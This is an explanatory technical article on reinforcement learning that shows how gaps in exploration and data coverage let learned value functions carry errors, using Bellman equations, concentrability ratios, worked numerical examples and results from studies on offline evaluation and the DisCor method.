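# How exploration coverage limits what a learned value function can know

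## Value functions, the Bellman equation and coverage

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program learns to make decisions from rewards. At each step, the program acts, its surroundings change, and it receives a reward, which is a number that scores the step. Over many steps, it looks for a way of acting that collects as much reward as it can. Engineers have used reinforcement learning to play games, control robots and, more recently, train large language models. Many of its methods rely on a value function, which estimates how much reward will follow from a situation or from taking a particular action in it.

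A program learns its value function from data that have gaps. A robot has not tried every movement in every posture, and hospital records hold few cases of a treatment that doctors avoid. Most learning methods fit each estimate to the estimates for what comes next, so an error in a situation the program never tried can spread to situations it tried thousands of times. Coverage is how well the data represent the situations and actions that matter. When the program gathers its own data, coverage depends on exploration, which means trying unfamiliar actions.

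### States, actions and values

The usual mathematical setting is the Markov decision process, which consists of states, actions, transition probabilities, rewards and a discount factor (Chen, Chi and colleagues, 2026, *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*). The agent, which is the program that makes the decisions, is in a state s, such as the position of a self-driving car or the condition of a patient. It takes an action a, receives a reward r(s, a), and moves to a next state s′ with a probability that depends only on s and a, not on how the agent reached s. A state together with one of its actions is a state-action pair. A policy π is the agent's rule for choosing actions, and it may involve chance.

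The discount factor γ, which is at least 0 and less than 1, sets how much later rewards count. A reward k steps away is multiplied by γ^k, so at γ = 0.9 a reward ten steps away keeps about 35% of its weight. The effective horizon, 1/(1 − γ), roughly measures how many steps ahead still matter. It is 10 at γ = 0.9 and 100 at γ = 0.99.

The value function Qπ(s, a) is the expected discounted sum of rewards when the agent takes action a in state s and follows policy π from then on:

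Qπ(s, a) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …]

Here r₀ is the reward for the first step, r₁ for the second, and E stands for the average over chance. Everything after r₀ is itself a discounted sum that starts one step later. Putting the value of the next pair in its place gives the Bellman equation, named after the mathematician Richard Bellman:

Qπ(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ E[Qπ(s′, a′)], where π picks a′

In words, the value of a pair equals its immediate reward plus the discounted value of the pair that follows. The best possible policy always picks the next action with the highest value, so for that policy a maximum replaces the average over next actions:

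Q∗(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ E[max over a′ of Q∗(s′, a′)]

An agent that has Q∗ needs nothing else to act well, since it can take the action with the largest value in each state. The maximum is over all available actions, including untried ones.

### A corridor of three squares

A corridor has three squares, numbered 1 to 3, with an exit after square 3. Each step forward moves the agent one square, and the step out of the exit gives the only reward, which is 10. With γ = 0.9, the true value of stepping forward is 10 in square 3, 0.9 × 10 = 9 in square 2, and 0.9 × 9 = 8.1 in square 1.

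A learner whose estimates all start at zero learns these numbers in reverse order, starting with the last square. Suppose that after each step it replaces its estimate for the square it just left with the reward it received plus 0.9 times its current estimate for the next square.

| Walks completed | Square 1 | Square 2 | Square 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| 2 | 0 | 9 | 10 |
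| 3 | 8.1 | 9 | 10 |

On the first walk, the steps out of squares 1 and 2 give no reward and lead to squares whose estimates are still zero, so only square 3's estimate changes. On the second walk, the step out of square 2 leads to square 3, whose estimate is now 10, so square 2's estimate rises to 9. Square 1's estimate doesn't change until the third walk.

Suppose square 2 also has a side door that leads out of the corridor and gives a reward of 2. The value of stepping forward from square 1 then depends on what the agent does in square 2. If the policy chooses between the door and the next square with equal probability, the value is 0.9 × (½ × 9 + ½ × 2) = 4.95. Under the best policy, it is 0.9 × max(9, 2) = 8.1.

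Repeated updates of this kind work in general because each round shrinks the largest error. If a round recomputes every pair from the true rewards and transition probabilities, the largest error in the table falls from e to at most γe. Chen and colleagues prove this by showing that averaging over next states and taking the best action cannot widen the largest gap between two tables of values, and that multiplying by γ narrows it. At γ = 0.9, 44 rounds cut the largest error to less than a hundredth of its original size. But the proof requires each round to update every pair. A pair that is left out keeps its error and can pass up to γ times that error to the pairs that lead to it.

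### Two kinds of training target

The corridor learner used bootstrapping, which means it trained each estimate towards a target that contained another of its own estimates. The alternative is to wait until the episode (one run from start to end) is over and use the reward actually collected, called the Monte Carlo return. After one walk to the exit, the return from square 1 is 0 + 0.9 × 0 + 0.81 × 10 = 8.1. A Monte Carlo learner therefore has all three values correct after one walk, whereas the bootstrapping learner needed three walks.

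Bootstrapping does better than Monte Carlo averaging when no single episode covers the whole route. Suppose some recorded walks go from square 1 to square 2 and out by the side door, while others start in square 2 and go on to the exit. The Monte Carlo average for stepping forward from square 1 is then 0.9 × 2 = 1.8, because every walk that began there ended at the side door. A learner that bootstraps with the maximum instead uses the value of 9 that it learned in square 2 from the other walks. It gets the correct value, 0.9 × 9 = 8.1, by combining parts of different walks into a route that no recorded walk followed in full.

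One can also correct Monte Carlo returns for the difference between policies by giving more weight to episodes that the policy of interest would have been likely to produce. Jiang and Xie (2025), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces*, show how badly this scales, using an example with one state and two actions. The data come from a policy that picks at random, and the policy of interest makes a fixed choice at each step. Over 20 steps, only one random episode in 1,048,576 matches its choice at every step. Yet a modest dataset is enough to learn what each action does, and a method that works state by state can use that.

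Bootstrapping can produce estimates that are consistent with one another but wrong. The Bellman error at a state-action pair is the gap between the two sides of the Bellman equation there, while the value error is the gap between the estimate and the true value. In the corridor with estimates of 16.2, 18 and 20 for stepping forward, squares 1 and 2 have no Bellman error, since 0.9 × 18 = 16.2 and 0.9 × 20 = 18, but both estimates are twice the true values. The only Bellman error is in square 3, where the estimate is 20 and the reward is 10.

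A classical bound, which Jiang and Xie restate, limits the largest value error to the largest Bellman error divided by 1 − γ. The bound is useful only if one can measure the Bellman error at every state-action pair. A learner with no data on the last step of the corridor measures a Bellman error of zero on its data, even though its values are off by 8.1, 9 and 10. Other values for square 3 would also have passed this check.

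### What the classical guarantee requires

Q-learning, the best-known bootstrapped method, puts the maximum into the target and moves each estimate only part of the way towards it:

new Q(s, a) = (1 − α) × old Q(s, a) + α × [r + γ × max over a′ of Q(s′, a′)]

The learning rate α, between 0 and 1, lets the estimate average over chance outcomes instead of jumping to the latest one. Watkins and Dayan (1992), in *Q-Learning*, proved that these estimates converge to Q∗ with probability 1 when there are finitely many states and actions and a look-up table holds a separate entry for each state-action pair. The proof also requires bounded rewards and, for each pair, learning rates that sum to infinity over successive visits while their squares have a finite sum. A rate of 1/(n + 1) at the nth visit meets this last condition.

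An infinite sum requires infinitely many visits, so the theorem holds only if the agent keeps trying every action in every state. Watkins and Dayan call this the most important condition and remark that no method could guarantee an optimal policy under weaker conditions. The reason is that an action the agent has stopped trying, or never tried, may be the best one.

Their proof also shows what happens to the estimate for a state-action pair that was never tried. It uses a card game in which each card records one experience, with its state, action, reward and next state. The cards are stacked in order, with the newest on top and a card holding the initial estimates at the bottom. To play a pair, the player searches down from the top for a matching card, then flips a biased coin that comes up heads with a probability equal to the learning rate. If it comes up heads, the player uses that card,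 and otherwise the search continues. The player receives the reward on the card used and moves to its next state, with only the cards below it left in play. If the search reaches the bottom, the game ends and the player receives the pair's initial estimate. The best average score from playing a pair equals its current Q-learning estimate, so a pair with no card keeps its initial estimate.

If a state-action pair has never been tried, it has no recorded transitions, so its value estimate is still the initial value the programmer set. The estimate for a pair with thousands of recorded transitions can also depend on an initial value. If those transitions lead to a state with an untried action, that action may have the highest estimated value there, and the Bellman update then uses its initial value to estimate the earlier pair.

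The theorem concerns the limit of endless data. For finite data, Chen and colleagues give the length of a single stream of experience that brings every Q-learning estimate within ε of the truth. Leaving out logarithmic factors and an initial settling-in period, it grows as

1 / (μ (1 − γ)⁴ ε²)

where μ is the long-run share of the data that goes to the least-visited pair. With 1,000 pairs that get equal shares, 1/μ is 1,000. If one of those pairs turns up only once in a million steps, 1/μ is a million, and the requirement grows a thousandfold however plentiful the data are elsewhere. A matching lower bound shows that Q-learning really does pay this price when high accuracy is the aim.

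### Who gathers the data

The behaviour policy gathers the data, and the target policy is the one whose value the learner is estimating. Learning is on-policy when the two are the same and off-policy when they differ. Singh and colleagues say that an on-policy algorithm learns strictly from the experience of the policy it executes, whereas an off-policy algorithm may update using actions the agent did not take. Q-learning is off-policy because its update uses the maximum value over the next actions, whichever action the agent takes. From the coin-tosser's walks in the corridor, an on-policy method learns a value of 4.95 for the first step, and Q-learning learns 8.1.

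An online learner gathers data while it learns, and an offline learner has a fixed dataset. This distinction is separate from the one between on-policy and off-policy learning. Q-learning with some random exploration, for instance, is off-policy and online. Offline learning is appealing where trial and error could hurt someone, and Jiang and Xie mention clinical trials and online education among its applications.

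*PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (Steier, 2025), a survey, distinguishes online learners, which create their own coverage, from offline learners, which are limited to the coverage of the data they are given. The contrast is useful, but it assumes that the online learner explores well. An online learner that stops trying an action early also has a gap in its data, and differs from an offline learner only because it could still return to that action and fill the gap.

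Off-policy learning brings distribution shift, which means that the states and actions in the training data differ from those on which the result is used. A small change in policy can produce a large shift, because a different action leads to different states, where further differences can arise.

### Coverage as a ratio

Suppose the target policy spends 10% of its time at a pair that makes up 0.1% of the data. The ratio between the two shares is 100. The largest such ratio over all pairs is the concentrability coefficient:

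C = max over (s, a) of (the policy's share of visits to (s, a)) / (the data's share of (s, a))

The policy's share discounts later visits by the same factor as rewards. C is always at least 1, and it equals 1 when the two sets of shares match exactly. It is infinite if the policy visits any pair that has no chance of appearing in the data. Pairs that the policy never visits do not raise C, however rare they are in the data.

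The ratio matters because it relates the error measured on the data to the error under the policy. If the squared Bellman error is 10 at the rare pair and zero elsewhere, its average over the data is 0.001 × 10 = 0.01, which looks like a good fit. Its average over the policy's own visits is 0.1 × 10 = 1, a hundred times as much.

Jiang and Xie extend this to the estimated value of a policy. For a method that minimises Bellman error on n data points, their bound on the error scales as the square root of C/n. The bound assumes that the set of candidate functions contains the true value function (realizability) and the Bellman update of each of its members (completeness). If the ratio C is 100 instead of 1, the same guarantee requires 100 times as much data.

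Single-policy concentrability bounds the ratio for one policy only, usually the best one. All-policy concentrability bounds it for every policy the learner might consider, which is a much stronger requirement on the dataset. Jiang and Xie give the example of a branching tree in which each path is a separate policy. With two actions and ten steps, there are 1,024 paths, and no dataset can bring the all-policy coefficient below 1,024. The single-policy coefficient can still be small. Chen and colleagues note that when it is close to 1, the data resemble an expert's decisions, and imitating them may be enough.

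### Estimates that share parameters

A look-up table isn't feasible when the state is a camera image. Function approximation replaces the table with a formula or a neural network that uses the same parameters for all states, so an update at one state changes the estimates at others. This lets a learner make sensible estimates for states it has never visited. However, Watkins and Dayan's convergence theorem for Q-learning assumes a table, and they warn that Q-learning may not converge correctly without one.

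For example, a straight line fitted to the corridor values 8.1, 9 and 10 predicts about 10.9 for a fourth square, behind a door that nobody has opened. The line would be the same whether the room held a reward of 100 or nothing. Extrapolation error is the gap between such a prediction and the true value at state-action pairs that are absent or rare in the data.

Sharing can also make up for thin data if the formula suits the problem. Jiang and Xie show that when values depend linearly on a few features, the data need to cover only the combinations of features that arise under the policy, and the error can stay bounded even where C is infinite. C is a worst-case measure, and a large value means that the data alone are not enough to guarantee an accurate estimate.

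Gaps in the data can therefore distort estimates even at states that the data cover well. In the corridor, a wrong estimate for the last step doubled the values of the two squares before it. The estimate for an untried state-action pair is just its initial value in a table, while in a fitted function it depends on data from other states and on the function's shape.

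## Two states and one missing transition

In the corridor, a learner with no data on the last step could satisfy every sampled equation with wrong values. The smallest example of this problem has two states. Fujimoto, Meger and colleagues (2022), in *Why Should I Trust You, Bellman?*, consider a first state that leads to a second, with a reward of zero everywhere, so the true value of every state-action pair is zero. The dataset contains the step from the first state to the second and nothing else. A learner therefore has one equation to satisfy:

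Q(first) = 0 + γ × Q(second)

If Q(first) = C and Q(second) = C/γ, the equation holds for any number C. With γ = 0.9, the true values of 0 and 0 satisfy it, but so do 9 and 10, or 900 and 1,000. The equation determines the ratio between the two estimates but not their size. A million more records of the same step would only repeat the equation. The learner needs a record of what happens after the second state.

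The Bellman error can also be large when the estimate for the only pair in the data is correct. If Q(first) = 0 and Q(second) = −10, the first estimate is exactly right, but its Bellman error is 0 − 0.9 × (−10) = 9. Anyone choosing between candidates by Bellman error on this dataset would prefer Q(first) = 900 and Q(second) = 1,000, which give an error of 0.

In a longer chain, the error reaches further back. Suppose n recorded steps lead to a pair with no data, and the estimate for that pair is wrong by E. If the learner satisfies the equation at every recorded step, each step multiplies the error by γ, so the estimate n steps before the gap is wrong by γⁿE. For E = 100, the errors are:

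| Steps before the gap | γ = 0.9 | γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90 | 99 |
| 10 | 35 | 90 |
| 50 | 0.5 | 61 |
| 100 | 0.003 | 37 |

Discounting makes a distant gap harmless at γ = 0.9, but at γ = 0.99, a common setting in practice, more than a third of the error remains after a hundred steps. The error also shrinks when the policy is less likely to reach the missing pair. If the policy takes the route there one time in ten, a tenth of the error is passed back.

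### The value-error formula

The chain is a special case of a formula that holds for any environment and any policy. Write Δ(s, a) for the value error, Q(s, a) − Qπ(s, a), and ε(s, a) for the Bellman error:

ε(s, a) = Q(s, a) − r(s, a) − γ E[Q(s′, a′)]

The true values have no Bellman error, so

0 = Qπ(s, a) − r(s, a) − γ E[Qπ(s′, a′)]

Subtracting the second line from the first removes the reward and leaves ε(s, a) = Δ(s, a) − γ E[Δ(s′, a′)], or

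Δ(s, a) = ε(s, a) + γ E[Δ(s′, a′)]

This has the form of a Bellman equation in which the Bellman error takes the place of the reward. The value error is therefore the discounted sum of the Bellman errors that the policy meets from (s, a) onwards:

Δ(s, a) = E[ε₀ + γε₁ + γ²ε₂ + …]

The weights 1, γ, γ², … add up to 1/(1 − γ), so dividing each weight by that total turns the sum into an average. This gives Theorem 1 of Fujimoto and colleagues, which states that the value error at a pair is 1/(1 − γ) times the average Bellman error over the pairs the policy visits from there on, with later visits discounted. If the episode in the two-state example ends after the second state, the estimates 9 and 10 have Bellman errors of 0 and 10. Their discounted sum is 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9, which is the value error at the first state.

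The Bellman errors in this average keep their signs, so positive and negative ones can cancel. Jiang and Xie average the formula over the states where episodes start, which gives the error in a policy's overall score. Because the errors can cancel, that score can be accurate even when the values of particular states are wrong. To guarantee accurate values at particular states, Jiang and Xie require data that cover what the policy visits from those states.

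### Why one missing pair is enough

The average in Theorem 1 has two parts, one from pairs in the data and one from pairs outside it. A learner that satisfies every sampled equation makes the first part zero, but the data doesn't constrain the second. This gives Corollary 1 of Fujimoto and colleagues. If the policy can get from some recorded pair to an unrecorded one, there are value functions with zero Bellman error on the entire dataset and a non-zero value error at a recorded pair. There are infinitely many such functions because the error can have any size.

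One can build such a function by inventing a reward that is b at the missing pair and zero everywhere else, computing the same policy's values under that reward in the same environment, and adding them to the true values. The sum has a Bellman error of b at the missing pair and zero at every recorded pair. If γ = 0.99 and the missing pair accounts for 1% of the policy's discounted visits from some recorded pair, the value error at that recorded pair is 0.01 × b/(1 − 0.99) = b, which equals the Bellman error at the missing pair.

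The corollary concerns which functions fit the data, and a particular learner may still choose one close to the true function. Knowledge beyond the data can narrow the choice. If every reward lies between 0 and 1, no value can exceed 1/(1 − γ), so a learner can discard any estimate above that limit. At γ = 0.99 the limit is 100, which still allows a wide range of estimates. Shared parameters narrow the choice further, which can make the estimates more or less accurate.

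### When a gap does no harm

A missing pair affects the value of a recorded pair only if the policy can reach the missing pair from the recorded one. If the data contain every pair in a set that the policy never leaves once inside, and the Bellman error is zero throughout the set, then every term in the value-error formula is zero, and so is the value error. The set has one equation for each unknown value, no equation refers to a pair outside the set, and the equations have a single solution because γ is less than 1.

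Suppose the second state in the example offers two actions, left and right. The data include a record of going left, which ends the episode, but no record of where going right leads. For a policy that always goes left, Q(left) = 0 and Q(first) = 0, even if the estimate for going right is a million. For a policy that goes right one time in a hundred, the set is no longer self-contained, and if Q(right) is wrong by 1,000, the estimate at the first state is wrong by 0.9 × 0.01 × 1,000 = 9.

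So a dataset can be complete for one policy and incomplete for another that differs from it in a single choice. The requirement is stricter for Q∗ because its equation takes a maximum over actions, so a self-contained set has to include every action in each of its states. The hopping-robot experiments below show what happens when some actions are missing.

Randomness also increases the data required, because one record of each pair isn't enough when the same action can lead to different places. Time can increase it too. Kolomeytsev (2026), in *A Convergence Framework for Deep V-Learning*, analyses tasks in which the state includes the number of steps remaining. Every step lowers that number by one, so a self-contained set that starts with 20 steps to go must include data from each later stage the policy can reach. Any number of records from only the first ten steps would leave the values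 undetermined, because none of those records reaches the end of the task.

### An inventory that seldom fills up

A stock-control experiment in *Q-Measure-Learning for Continuous State RL* (Wang, 2026) shows what this looks like when coverage is uneven. Wang simulated a shop that stocks two items and has room for 15 units of each. In every period the program orders up to 10 units of the first item and up to 8 of the second, customers buy random quantities, and the shop pays for orders, storage and lost sales. The program chose its orders at random and learned Q∗ from a single run, with γ = 0.7. It estimated the value at each point from a weighted average over nearby visited points. For comparison, Wang used a model of the shop to compute near-optimal values by dynamic programming on a grid of 61,875 state-action pairs.

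In the main experiment, demand averaged about 5 units of the first item and 4 of the second. Random orders also average 5 and 4, so stock levels covered their entire range. The learned values had the right shape but were about 0.1 above the benchmark. A uniform shift doesn't affect decisions, because an agent compares actions within the same state. The learned ordering policy closely resembled the benchmark's.

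Uneven errors in a value function can lead an agent to choose worse actions. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) restates a bound that Singh and Yee proved in 1994. If every state's estimated value is within e of the optimal one, an agent that picks its actions by looking one step ahead with those estimates loses at most 2γe/(1 − γ) in value. The bound is 4.7e at γ = 0.7 and 198e at γ = 0.99.

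Wang then raised average demand to about 8 and 7 units. Customers now wanted three more units of each item per period than the random orders supplied, so the shelves were usually almost empty and the data covered only states where both stocks were low. The estimates were accurate for those states but unreliable elsewhere.

The self-contained argument may explain why the corner came out right. The program tried all 99 possible orders there, so no action was missing. Even the largest order exceeds average demand by only two units of the first item and one of the second, so leaving the corner takes several periods of heavy ordering. At γ = 0.7, an error five steps away shrinks to 17% of its size. At γ = 0.99, it would keep 95%, and the corner would be much less protected. This explanation is an inference from the set-up, since Wang reports the pattern without testing its cause.

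Wang's theory covers only the first experiment. It bounds the largest error from averaging over neighbours anywhere in the state space, and the bound grows with the ratio of the highest to the lowest data density. If a region has no data, the ratio is infinite and the bound guarantees nothing, even for the corner where the estimates were good.

### Small Bellman errors with complete data

A small Bellman error can accompany a large value error even when no transitions are missing. Suppose every estimate is too high by 1. The left side of the Bellman equation is then too high by 1 and the right side by γ, so the Bellman error is only 1 − γ, or 0.01 at γ = 0.99. If each estimate is instead off by +1 or −1 at random, the value error is the same size, but the average absolute Bellman error is 1, a hundred times larger.

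Fujimoto and colleagues extend the classical bound on the largest errors to average errors and add a lower bound. If the average absolute Bellman error over a policy's visits is 1, the average absolute value error lies between 1/(1 + γ) and 1/(1 − γ). At γ = 0.99, that range is about 0.5 to 100. A Bellman error of exactly zero everywhere guarantees correct values, but a neural network trained for a limited time never reaches exactly zero, and the size of a nonzero Bellman error is a poor guide to the value error.

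They tested this on simulated robots in MuJoCo, a physics simulator, with three ways of learning values:

- Bellman residual minimisation adjusts the estimates on both sides of the Bellman equation to make the squared gap between them as small as possible.
- Fitted Q-evaluation treats the right-hand side as a fixed target, computed from an older copy of the network, and adjusts only the estimate on the left. The copy then follows the network slowly.
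- Monte Carlo learning fits the estimates to the rewards actually collected.

In one experiment the data were a single run of 1,000 steps by the policy under evaluation, so no relevant transition was missing. On HalfCheetah, a two-legged running robot, the results were:

| Method | Average Bellman error | Average value error |
|---|---|---|
| Bellman residual minimisation | 0.41 | 23.39 |
| Fitted Q-evaluation | 0.76 | 8.89 |
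| Monte Carlo | 2.76 | 2.75 |

The order of the methods reverses from one column to the other. The first method can do so badly because its estimates can all be shifted by the same amount with little effect on the Bellman error. At γ = 0.99, raising or lowering every estimate by 23 adds only 0.23 to that error, so reducing the error does little to remove the shift. The reversal did not hold on Ant, a four-legged robot, where Monte Carlo learning had both the smallest Bellman error and the smallest value error.

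Bellman residual minimisation has a further problem when transitions are random, which MuJoCo avoids because its physics is deterministic. Suppose an action leads with equal chance to a state worth 0 or a state worth 20, with no reward and γ = 0.9. The correct estimate for the action is 9, but each recorded transition shows a gap of 9 or −9. The method can shrink the average squared gap by moving the two states' values closer together, away from the correct 0 and 20. Jiang and Xie describe two remedies. One draws two independent next states from the same state and action, which requires a simulator. The other fits a second function to estimate how much of the squared gap is due to chance.

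*Offline Policy Evaluation via Mixed Bellman Residuals and Adaptive Critic Representations* (2026) treats the weakness of the Bellman error as well known and avoids squaring individual gaps. Instead, it multiplies each gap by a weighting function and averages the products so that chance differences cancel, then looks for values that pass this check under many weightings. Because the averages include only recorded transitions, this kind of check cannot detect an error at an unrecorded pair.

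### Simulated robots and noisy data

In their main experiment, Fujimoto and colleagues introduced gaps by collecting the data with a different policy from the one they were evaluating. The target policy was an expert controller that they had trained for 3 million steps, and the behaviour policy was the same controller with noise. At noise level 0.3, for example, the behaviour policy took a random action 30% of the time and otherwise took the expert's action plus random noise with a standard deviation of 0.3, where actions ranged from −1 to 1. Each dataset held a million transitions. To find the true value of a state-action pair, they reset the simulator to that pair and ran the expert for 1,000 steps.

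Actions in these tasks are continuous, so the noisy controller never took exactly the action the expert would have chosen. But every target includes the estimate for the expert's action in the next state. Strictly speaking, the state-action pairs these targets need are all missing at every noise level, and the concentrability coefficient is infinite. The noise level changes how far the nearest recorded actions are from the missing ones.

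The next table gives the results for HalfCheetah. The Bellman errors are mean squares. The value errors are fractions of the average true value under the expert, so 0.50 means the estimates were off by half that average.

| Noise | Residual minimisation: Bellman error | Residual minimisation: value error | Fitted Q-evaluation: Bellman error | Fitted Q-evaluation: value error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
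| None | 0.96 | 0.03 | 38.96 | 0.03 |
| 0.1 | 2.02 | 0.36 | 1,375.71 | 0.13 |
| 0.2 | 0.70 | 0.47 | 2,441.75 | 0.12 |
| 0.3 | 0.34 | 0.49 | 1,219.08 | 0.18 |
| 0.4 | 0.18 | 0.48 | 244.47 | 0.21 |
| 0.5 | 0.09 | 0.50 | 144.04 | 0.25 |

For Bellman residual minimisation, the value error rose from 0.03 to 0.50 while the Bellman error fell from 0.96 to 0.09. A uniform shift cannot explain this. A mean square of 0.09 means a typical Bellman error of about 0.3, which on complete data would allow an average value error of at most 0.3/(1 − 0.99) = 30. The average true value was about 1,380, so a value error of 0.50 means an actual error of around 690. By the value-error formula, most of the Bellman error must lie at pairs outside the data.

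Fitted Q-evaluation had the lower value error on all 25 noisy datasets, five for each of five robots, despite its far larger Bellman errors. Its value error was 0.10 against 0.63 on Humanoid at noise 0.5, and 0.40 against 0.60 on Hopper at noise 0.4. The HalfCheetah figures at noise 0.1 and 0.2 make fitted Q-evaluation look better than it was, because Fujimoto and colleagues left several diverged runs out of its averages. This exclusion doesn't affect the comparison at the three higher noise levels.

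The data did little to constrain Bellman residual minimisation. Its estimates were usually closer to the value of the noisy behaviour policy than to the expert's. When Fujimoto and colleagues used the method to evaluate a weaker controller, trained for a tenth as long, its estimates on the noisiest datasets were the same as for the expert. The two controllers choose different actions in the next state, but those actions were not recorded, and the method had adjusted their estimated values until they fitted.

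The Bellman error is more useful when it is measured on data from the target policy. Among HalfCheetah value functions trained by residual minimisation on datasets with different amounts of noise, its correlation with value error was 0.95 when measured on the expert's data. On data gathered at noise 0.1, the correlation was −0.46, so functions with smaller Bellman errors tended to be less accurate. *Bellman Residual Minimization for Control* (2026) describes an earlier comparison in which the Bellman error could also be a poor guide to learning a good policy unless the data matched what the best policy visits.

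### Why fitted Q-evaluation did better

Fitted Q-evaluation and Bellman residual minimisation give different results in the two-state example. Suppose a table starts with an estimate of 10 for the first state, which is wrong, and 0 for the second, which is right. Fitted Q-evaluation leaves the second estimate unchanged and moves the first to 0.9 × 0 = 0, so both are now right. Bellman residual minimisation changes both estimates until the first is 0.9 times the second. With gradient descent, it stops at about 4.5 and 5.0, where the Bellman error is zero but the second estimate is now wrong too.

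If the table starts with 0 for the first state and 10 for the second, fitted Q-evaluation ends at 9 and 10, and residual minimisation ends at about 5.0 and 5.5. Fitted Q-evaluation does worse here. Its advantage depends on a good estimate for the missing pair, and it cannot correct a bad one.

Proposition 5 of Fujimoto and colleagues makes this condition exact. After one perfect update, the new value error at a recorded pair is γ times the average old error at the pairs that follow it. The largest error on the data is therefore sure to shrink if

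γ × (largest average error at the following pairs) < (largest error at the recorded pairs)

Suppose γ = 0.99 and the largest error on the data is 10. If the errors at the following pairs average at most 8, the update reduces the largest error on the data to 7.92 or less. If they average 12 for some pair in the data, the largest error rises to 11.88. When the following pairs are all in the data, their errors can't exceed 10, so the largest error falls to 9.9 or less. For the error to shrink when some are missing, the network has to estimate the missing pairs about as well as the pairs it was trained on.

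This generalisation has to work during training, because fitted Q-evaluation uses the network's estimates for unrecorded pairs as the next round's targets. In ordinary supervised learning, the targets are fixed, and accuracy on new cases matters once training is over. Early in training, the network has not yet learned which features of a state matter, so its estimates may be poor targets. Fujimoto and colleagues suggest that this helps explain why reinforcement learning is so sensitive to small changes in its settings. When parameters are shared, repeated updates can make the errors grow without limit, as happened in the HalfCheetah runs that diverged.

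The loss that fitted Q-evaluation minimises doesn't show whether the condition holds. Across its HalfCheetah value functions, the loss had a correlation of 0.62 with value error on data gathered at noise 0.1, and the Bellman error had a correlation of 0.57. On Walker2d, a two-legged walking robot, both correlations were −0.90.

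## A seven-state tree: why an agent's own data may leave its errors in place

The learners in the two-state example and the robot experiments worked from fixed data, but an agent that gathers its own data can fill in what is missing. If it overrates an action, it will take that action and see what follows. Kumar, Gupta and Levine (2020) argue in *DisCor* that this feedback often fails to correct the error when the agent bootstraps and its estimates share parameters. Errors can persist even if the data contain every transition in the environment, because the agent's behaviour determines how much weight each transition gets.

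### Corrective feedback

Suppose lever A on a machine pays 5 and lever B pays 3, but an agent estimates 5 for A and 8 for B. The agent pulls B, receives 3, lowers its estimate for B and soon switches to A. Kumar and colleagues call this corrective feedback, because the mistake leads the agent to collect the data that fix it. It works only for overrated actions. If the estimates were 2 for A and 3 for B, the agent would keep pulling B and, without some exploration, never learn that A pays more.

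The lever's payment is the true value, so every pull moves the estimate in the right direction. A bootstrapped target may not, because it relies on another estimate. If the corridor learner overrates square 3, its estimate for square 2 will stay too high even after a thousand more visits to square 2. Only experience in square 3 can correct the error, and every complete walk down the corridor provides it. In a branching environment, visits are spread over many later states, and the one with the wrong value may get very few.

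### The tree, round by round

The example in *DisCor* is a tree with a root, two middle states and four leaves. Each state has two actions, left and right. Either action at a leaf gives a reward and ends the episode. An agent that chooses left or right with equal probability visits the root in every episode, each middle state in half of them, and each leaf in a quarter. *DisCor* draws some states as circles and others as boxes. States of the same shape share parameters, so an update to one circle shifts the estimates at the other circles.

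The following numbers illustrate the mechanism and do not come from the paper. One leaf gives a reward of 10, the other three give none, and γ = 0.9. The true values are 10 at the winning leaf, 9 at the middle state above it, 8.1 at the root and zero elsewhere. The agent keeps one estimate per state, for the better of its two actions. The root and the winning leaf share a parameter c, with the leaf's estimate equal to c and the root's equal to 0.81c. The middle state above the winning leaf has its own estimate, b. The other four states have separate estimates, which are already correct at zero. The function can therefore represent the true values exactly, with c = 10 and b = 9.

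At the start, c = 10 and b = 0, so only the middle state is wrong. In each round, the agent computes a target for every state from its current estimates. It then chooses the parameters that minimize the squared error, weighting each state by how often the agent visits it. The root therefore counts four times as much as the winning leaf.

In round 1, the middle state's target is 0.9 × 10 = 9, and its estimate becomes correct. The root's target is 0.9 × 0 = 0, while the leaf's is 10. The agent has to choose the c that minimises

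(0.81c − 0)² + ¼(c − 10)²

which is 2.76. The leaf started with the right estimate and had the right target, and its estimate still fell from 10 to 2.76, because the root had a wrong target and more weight.

In round 2, the root's target is 0.9 × 9 = 8.1, which agrees with the leaf's target, so c returns to 10. But the middle state's value drops to 0.9 × 2.76 = 2.48 because it is computed from the leaf's erroneous estimate. In round 3, that error reaches the root, and the leaf's estimate falls again.

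| Round | Winning leaf | Middle state | Root |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0 | 8.1 |
| 1 | 2.76 | 9 | 2.23 |
| 2 | 10 | 2.48 | 8.1 |
| 3 | 4.76 | 9 | 3.85 |
| 4 | 10 | 4.28 | 8.1 |
| 5 | 6.20 | 9 | 5.02 |
| 6 | 10 | 5.58 | 8.1 |
| True value | 10 | 9 | 8.1 |

The swings shrink by about 28% every two rounds, and all the estimates settle within 0.1 of their true values after 28 rounds. If the agent prefers the other branches and reaches the winning leaf on only one walk in a hundred, this takes about 600 rounds.

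Working upwards from the leaves avoids this problem. If the first round puts all the weight on the leaves, c stays at 10. The second round adds the middle states, and b becomes 9. By the time the root gets any weight, its target is 8.1, which fits c = 10. A look-up table would also have every value correct after two rounds, under any weighting that includes every state, because the root's wrong target could not change the leaf's entry.

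Kumar and colleagues draw the same contrast for their own tree. Training on the agent's own data has still not converged after ten rounds, whereas the leaf-first order converges in three. The published version of their paper adds a computed example, a short chain with a two-parameter value function. The only reward follows an action that the agent takes one time in a thousand. After one update weighted by the agent's own behaviour, the error against Q∗ barely changed, rising from 0.007177 to 0.007179. The same update with equal weights cut the error by a third, to 0.004776, and putting more weight on transitions with accurate targets cut it by 93%, to 0.000506.

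### The exponential bound

Theorem 3.1 in *DisCor* extends the example to trees with H levels and about 2^H states. The theorem concerns the number of rounds needed to reach Q∗ when the weights follow either the current policy's visits or a replay buffer, which is a store of transitions from the agent's past policies. It states that this number grows at least in proportion to

γ^(−H)

if the estimates converge at all. The assumptions are favourable to the learner in most respects:

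- Transitions and rewards are deterministic, and a single action at a single leaf pays a reward of 1.
- The value function is linear in a set of features that can represent Q∗ almost perfectly.
- Every transition is available, and each round finds the exact best fit for its weights.
- The parameters start at or near zero, and the policy keeps some minimum probability of taking each action.

At γ = 0.99, γ^(−H) is only 2.7 rounds for a tree of 100 levels, which is fewer than even a look-up table would need. It rises to about 23,000 at 1,000 levels. Kumar and colleagues give a figure of around 10⁹ for that depth because their calculation also includes a factor for a policy that takes every action at least 1% of the time.

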